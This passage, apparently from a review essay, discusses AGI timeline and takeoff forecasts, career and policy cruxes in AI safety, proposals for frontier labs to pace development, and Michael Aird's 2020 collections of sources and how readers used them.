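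A constant 1.7-fold speed-up would compress ten years of progress into about six. For an explosion, the speed-up has to keep growing, as in Yudkowsky's example of the tool that does half the work. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, provides some support for this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote in December that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in what models can do. AI can look for better algorithms without waiting for new chip factories. But testing them takes computing power, which Kaplan still considered perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a shortage could limit the pace.

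Other forecasters expect a somewhat later date. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October that AGI was two to three years away, or late 2028 to late 2029. Before METR's study came out, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. That is compatible with the November forecast if the AI arrives late in the year. These forecasters differ by a few years at most, whereas in 2019 Taylor was questioning a claim of twenty years.

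On takeoff, the public record up to 2025 looked fairly smooth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) noted that the length of software tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every 135 days, compared with about every 210 days historically. He saw no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly scaled up training. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

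Recent developments give some support to both sides of the 2008 debate. AI now speeds up AI development, the feedback that Yudkowsky described and that Hanson was still waiting to see in 2013. But this is happening inside large companies with close rivals rather than in a small, isolated project. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched a model that scored 55 on one index of ability, ahead of three leading American models on 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. So far this is closer to the crowded contest that Hanson expected. If the feedback kept strengthening inside one company, though, that company could still gain a lead that the others never close.

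### From beliefs to a job

Someone who expects powerful AI soon still has to decide what to do about it. Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used his January 2020 talk to present the argument that had persuaded him personally. It had five links:

1. AGI would be a very big deal if it arrived in a world like the present one.
2. It could plausibly come fairly soon, and before anything else as big.
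3. People can do good by thinking about it in advance.
4. AI developers will put good alignment solutions to use.
5. His own research was of the useful kind.

Each link was a crux for his job. If he had given up any of the first three, he would have had little reason to work on AI safety at all. The fourth is a crux for technical research in particular, because someone who thinks developers will ignore good solutions has reason to try to change the developers or the laws that bind them instead. If he had given up only the fifth, he could have moved to another research project.

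The argument can be worth acting on even if it is quite uncertain. If it depends on five independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, there is about a 33% chance that all five are true. A one-in-three chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe may still be better than the alternatives.

Events since 2020 have strengthened the second link more than the others. They have also complicated the third, because less time remains to do work in advance. A student who starts a five-year doctorate now will finish after every date in the forecasts above. The fourth link leads to policy.

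### A search for a double crux

In 2018 Richard Ngo and Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, held a public double crux in Berkeley on whether people worried about AI should go into policy and strategy. Ngo was optimistic about such careers and Pace was pessimistic. Ngo's write-up, "Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work", is one of Aird's two entries on governance.

They came nowhere near a double crux at the event. They kept talking afterwards and found that they disagreed about a more general question, where impact comes from. Pace thought impact was "heavy-tailed", meaning that a few extreme successes account for most of the good that people do.

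This matters when choosing a career. Suppose that 999 people in a field each do one unit of good and one person does 10,000. That one person accounts for 91% of the total. Someone who expects impact to be distributed this way will look for a field where such an outlier is possible and care little about the typical career in it. They will choose research if they think it occasionally produces a great insight while policy work offers steady, modest gains. Someone who thinks the gains in research are more even, or that policy also has rare moments when one well-placed official makes an enormous difference, can reasonably choose policy.

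The two men had started with a question about government and ended with one about the shape of a distribution. Neither could settle it in an evening, but they now knew what to argue about. More facts about how legislatures work would have done little to change Pace's mind unless they were relevant to the size of the rare successes.

The speed of takeoff also affects which work to prioritise. If weaker AI transforms the economy for several years first, as Christiano expected, officials will have time to learn and act, and will need advisers. If an AI goes from harmless to dominant in a weekend, most officials will be irrelevant. Pace was still revising his view in 2020, when he published "My Updating Thoughts on AI policy", the other entry on governance in Aird's collection.

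### Laws and proposals to slow down

Governments have since passed AI safety laws that policy specialists can work on. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York followed with a similar law in December. Such laws make developers more open, but don't limit how fast they develop AI.

The pace of development now divides the field. In an October 2025 post on LessWrong, the physicist Max Tegmark described two camps in AI safety. One camp considers superintelligence inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, and safely. The other wants nobody to race towards it. Tegmark thought a public statement that month against building superintelligence had clearly separated the camps, because the heads of the leading American AI companies had all declined to sign it, although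 several had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

A year later, the companies' positions are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* cites chief executive Dario Amodei's call for coordination on "pacing the frontier". Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company to check this information.

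OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He proposed basing the limits on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before companies train it further to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but thought pretraining loss was a weak basis for a limit because it leaves out much of what makes models capable and companies could game it. A cap on loss would also encourage them to put more effort into the later training, which the measure doesn't cover.

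These proposals fit neither of Tegmark's camps, because the companies would keep building but stop at agreed points. Whether they would stop is the same question as in Shlegeris's fourth link, on a larger scale. The answer also affects the forecasts, since Lifland and colleagues expect automated AI researchers in 2027 only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown.

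## Aird's other collections and how useful readers found them

On 9 March 2020, less than three weeks before posting the AI list, Aird published a post on the EA Forum under the name MichaelA. In it, Aird explained what such lists were for and asked other effective altruists to write more summaries and collections. The word "Collection" at the top of the AI list links to that post.

### The case for collecting

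Effective altruism was a young movement, and people often discussed its ideas in conversation or in fragments spread across many websites. Aird thought researchers who couldn't find earlier work would repeat it. Writers also used different names for the same idea, or used one name for several.

A good summary is useful but can take a lot of work. A collection takes much less, because someone researching a topic keeps notes on sources anyway and only has to post them. Aird also hoped readers would add missing sources, which would make the list more useful to everyone, including the person who started it.

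In a comment under the post, Aird considered whether collections were needed, given that academic papers already have reference lists. Aird answered that reference lists contain many loosely relevant sources and usually leave out blog posts and podcasts, which can be among the best material on a neglected topic. People may also never look for the right paper if they don't know the topic exists. Aird was unsure about this answer at first, but later added a note to the comment that reported being more convinced and counted readers' upvotes as weak evidence.

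Aird wrote in the post that it probably wasn't worth collecting sources on less obscure topics, such as existential risk, because readers could find a recent paper and follow its references. AI risk was hardly obscure in this community by March 2020, so the AI list looks like an exception to that advice. I think the exception was reasonable. Only a handful of the list's 35 entries are formal papers or reports, such as Dafoe's research agenda. People were disagreeing with each other on Facebook, in a comment thread under a book review and in a talk to a student club, and a paper's references would seldom have led anyone to those places. The advice applies better to a post like "What failure looks like", which a regular LessWrong reader would probably have come across anyway.

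### The companion lists

Aird posted most of the early collections within about five weeks. These are the main ones, with dates from *MichaelA's Quick takes* where the collection was a comment in that thread.

| Date in 2020 | Subject | What Aird gathered |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Information hazards | Sources |
| 24 February | Differential progress (advancing safer technologies ahead of dangerous ones) | Mainly sources that use the term |
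| 24 February | Collapse of civilisation, and recovery from it | Sources |
| 27 February | Ways of doing harm by accident | Sources |
| 28 February | Global catastrophic risk | Definitions |
| By 9 March | The long reflection | Quotations |
| 26 March | How social movements rise and fall | Sources |
| 28 March | Disagreements about AI risk | Sources |
| 30 March | Dystopias and lasting totalitarianism | Sources |

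The collapse list includes two works that a keyword search would miss because neither uses the word "collapse". They are an essay by Nick Beckstead and a paper by Seth Baum and colleagues, and Aird considered both very relevant. Aird also specified which minutes of an interview with Stuart Armstrong to listen to.

Aird collected definitions of global catastrophic risk after starting to write about it and realising that the term had no settled meaning. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković had written that a catastrophe with 10 million deaths would count and one with 10,000 would not, but left the range between them vague. Another definition requires a threat that could kill at least 10% of the world's population, which Aird put at about 750 million people. A pandemic that killed 50 million would count under the first definition but fall far short of the second. People who knew the subject well still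 defined the term differently, although it was one of the topics Aird had thought too well known for a list of sources.

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, once safe from existential risk, would take its time to work out what kind of future it wants. Aird found few public discussions of the idea and collected all the relevant quotations, partly to show readers how little there was and that they therefore had a decent chance of contributing something new. In early March, this was the only collection Aird had made into a full post.

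Two works, Sittler's "A shift in arguments for AI risk" and Dafoe's research agenda, appear on both the dystopia list and the AI list. Aird put them on the dystopia list for their discussion of "robust totalitarianism", a repressive regime stable enough to last.

By July, Aird had also built a database of existential risk estimates, which collects people's numbers instead of their arguments.

### From sources to questions

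On 29 July 2020 Aird published Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists*, which comes closer than the AI list to stating cruxes. Longtermists give high priority to improving the long-term future. Aird took that goal for granted and asked where they disagree about how to pursue it. The post divides each topic into broad questions and then narrower ones, with sources in linked documents.

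Aird wrote that the questions could be seen as revealing a "double crux" behind longtermists' different strategies. This fits questions on which longtermists disagree and therefore act differently. But Aird also included questions that some longtermists seemed not to have noticed. A question that neither of two people has thought of can't be the reason they disagree, though considering it might change both of their plans.

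The first questions in the AI branch are whether people can build AGI or other world-transforming AI, and whether they are likely to. The next is what form such AI would take, with agents and comprehensive AI services as examples. Readers can find the case for services in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which is on the AI list.

The next topic is timelines, which Aird split into how hard the various advances are, how much effort people will put into them, and how discontinuous progress will be, both on the way to human-level AI and beyond it. He also included the question of whether past trends will continue. The AI list has several works on these questions, including Grace's study of sudden jumps in other technologies and the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

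The branch then covers how much longtermists should prioritise AI. This depends partly on how hard AI safety is and whether other people would handle the problem adequately without them. Companies might solve some safety problems to make their products more useful, and clearer evidence of danger might make people more careful. LeCun and Russell's exchange is about much the same thing, since LeCun expected people to notice bad objectives and fix them. The last questions are about what forms a catastrophe might take and how best to reduce the risk, including whether safety work might itself speed up AI.

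Readers improved the post in the comments. One with a background in population biology explained that after a collapse, a small population would be more likely to die out from poor conditions or lost knowledge than from a lack of genetic diversity. Aird had already suspected this and became more confident. Another reader suggested listing sources for each question, and Aird pointed out that the linked documents already did this.

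Aird also hoped that someone would survey longtermists about their answers. A commenter who had run unpublished internal surveys of this kind at two research institutes was sceptical. The commenter said that types of AI risk were hard to define and that people interpreted any definition differently. Many seemed to have no stable view and to make up a number when asked. The commenter thought a database of estimates was more useful because it shows how widely the estimates vary.

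That experience is a reason to be careful with cruxes in general. If one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another at 1%, they may mean different outcomes by "catastrophe".

### Mowshowitz's questions

Zvi Mowshowitz starts with that problem in *The Crux List*. Before discussing how likely a catastrophe is, he asks which outcomes would count as one. Would it be a catastrophe if humanity never went to the stars, or if people chose to die out slowly and pleasantly? He mentions a Twitter thread in which people disagreed strongly about most of 20 such scenarios.

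He covers a narrower subject than Aird's crucial questions do, mainly the chance of a catastrophe from losing control of AGI, but in much more detail. Under "Is intelligence a big deal?", for example, he asks whether cleverer beings usually outmanoeuvre less clever ones, and whether a corporation is already a kind of superintelligence. Fodor and Shah's exchange on Aird's AI list is partly about this.

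Mowshowitz cites very few sources, although he hoped to add links over time. A reader could use his questions to find a point of disagreement, then turn to Aird's list for the older arguments about it. Mowshowitz advises against reading all his questions in order. He thinks people often ask how likely an outcome is because they hope for it and are working backwards. He suggests that anyone trying to understand a scenario just ask what would happen.

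### What readers told Aird

In September 2020 Aird surveyed readers about everything Aird had written, not just the AI list. Twenty-two people replied, and Aird analysed the first 21 responses in *MichaelA's Quick takes*.

Nine people answered the question about changed beliefs, and most described fairly small changes. The works they named included the database of existential risk estimates and a directory of open research questions. Five answered the question about changed decisions or plans. One said that something Aird wrote had contributed meaningfully to a piece of work, which Aird considered quite valuable. Aird doesn't mention the AI list in his account of the replies.

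Readers found the summaries and collections very useful, but some were less impressed by Aird's original research. The difference was larger than Aird had expected, and it made Aird more confident that the collections were worth making. It was also puzzling, because the original research seemed to have helped Aird's applications for jobs and grants, and there was no sign that the collections had. Aird suspected that much of the writing was more useful to newcomers than to people with long experience in effective altruism.

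Aird warned that the sample was small, that people who liked the work were probably more likely to respond, and that respondents may have been trying to spare Aird's feelings. These are good reasons to discount the praise, but they don't obviously explain why the same people preferred the collections to the research.

Three days later, Howie Lempel, who had written for 80,000 Hours, offered the explanation that most original research has a much narrower audience than a summary or collection. If 15 of the 21 respondents could use a collection and only three could use a research post, the collection would get more praise even if the research had helped those three people far more. Aird replied that people outside the intended audience would be more likely to call the research irrelevant, or not mention it, than to say it wasn't useful, but he accepted that some might not realise they were outside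 it. Lempel still thought that the collections were useful and that there were too few of them.

### What became of the lists

In May 2020 Aaron Gertler, who worked on the EA Forum, told Aird that he expected to link to many of his collections in the years to come. Aird was less hopeful. He guessed that most people who could use the collections would never know they existed, and suggested that a central wiki might eventually absorb them.

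The EA Forum's tags and the EA Wiki partly replaced Aird's collections. The Forum introduced tags in 2020, which let readers find all its posts on a topic in one place. Aird then removed the Forum posts from the differential progress list because a tag collected them. In April 2021, Aird marked the list on accidental harm as superseded by an EA Wiki entry. Tags only cover Forum posts, and Aird thought collections were still useful for material elsewhere. The AI list includes a lot of that material, such as talks on YouTube and an 80,000 Hours interview.

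Aird also turned some later comments into full posts, though the AI list remained a comment. One of those posts was a February 2022 collection of ten works on whether people interested in AI governance should focus on the European Union.

Aird appears to have stopped adding to *Collection of discussions of key cruxes related to AI safety/alignment* in 2020. The Garfinkel interview is the latest addition that can be dated, and nothing on the list is from 2021 or later. The list therefore omits the long conversations Yudkowsky had with Ngo, Christiano and others in late 2021, which continued several of the arguments covered in the collection.

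The request for Cottier and Shah's post is still the only suggestion under the AI list. Aird had posted the collection on social movements two days earlier, and people were still suggesting works for it in April 2023. Some of the difference may be because that collection is on the EA Forum, while the AI list is on LessWrong.

Later citations of the AI list seem very rare. Pablo Stafforini, who edited the EA Wiki, includes *Collection of discussions of key cruxes related to AI safety/alignment* in his online bibliography. His entry reproduces the opening of the list without comment, so he thought the list worth recording, but it is unclear whether he used it.

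Aird did not cite the AI list either in a mid-2021 draft of grant ideas, though there was an obvious opportunity. One idea was to pay for more surveys and double cruxes on important topics, and Aird named the database, the crucial questions and Cottier and Shah's post as examples of useful earlier work.
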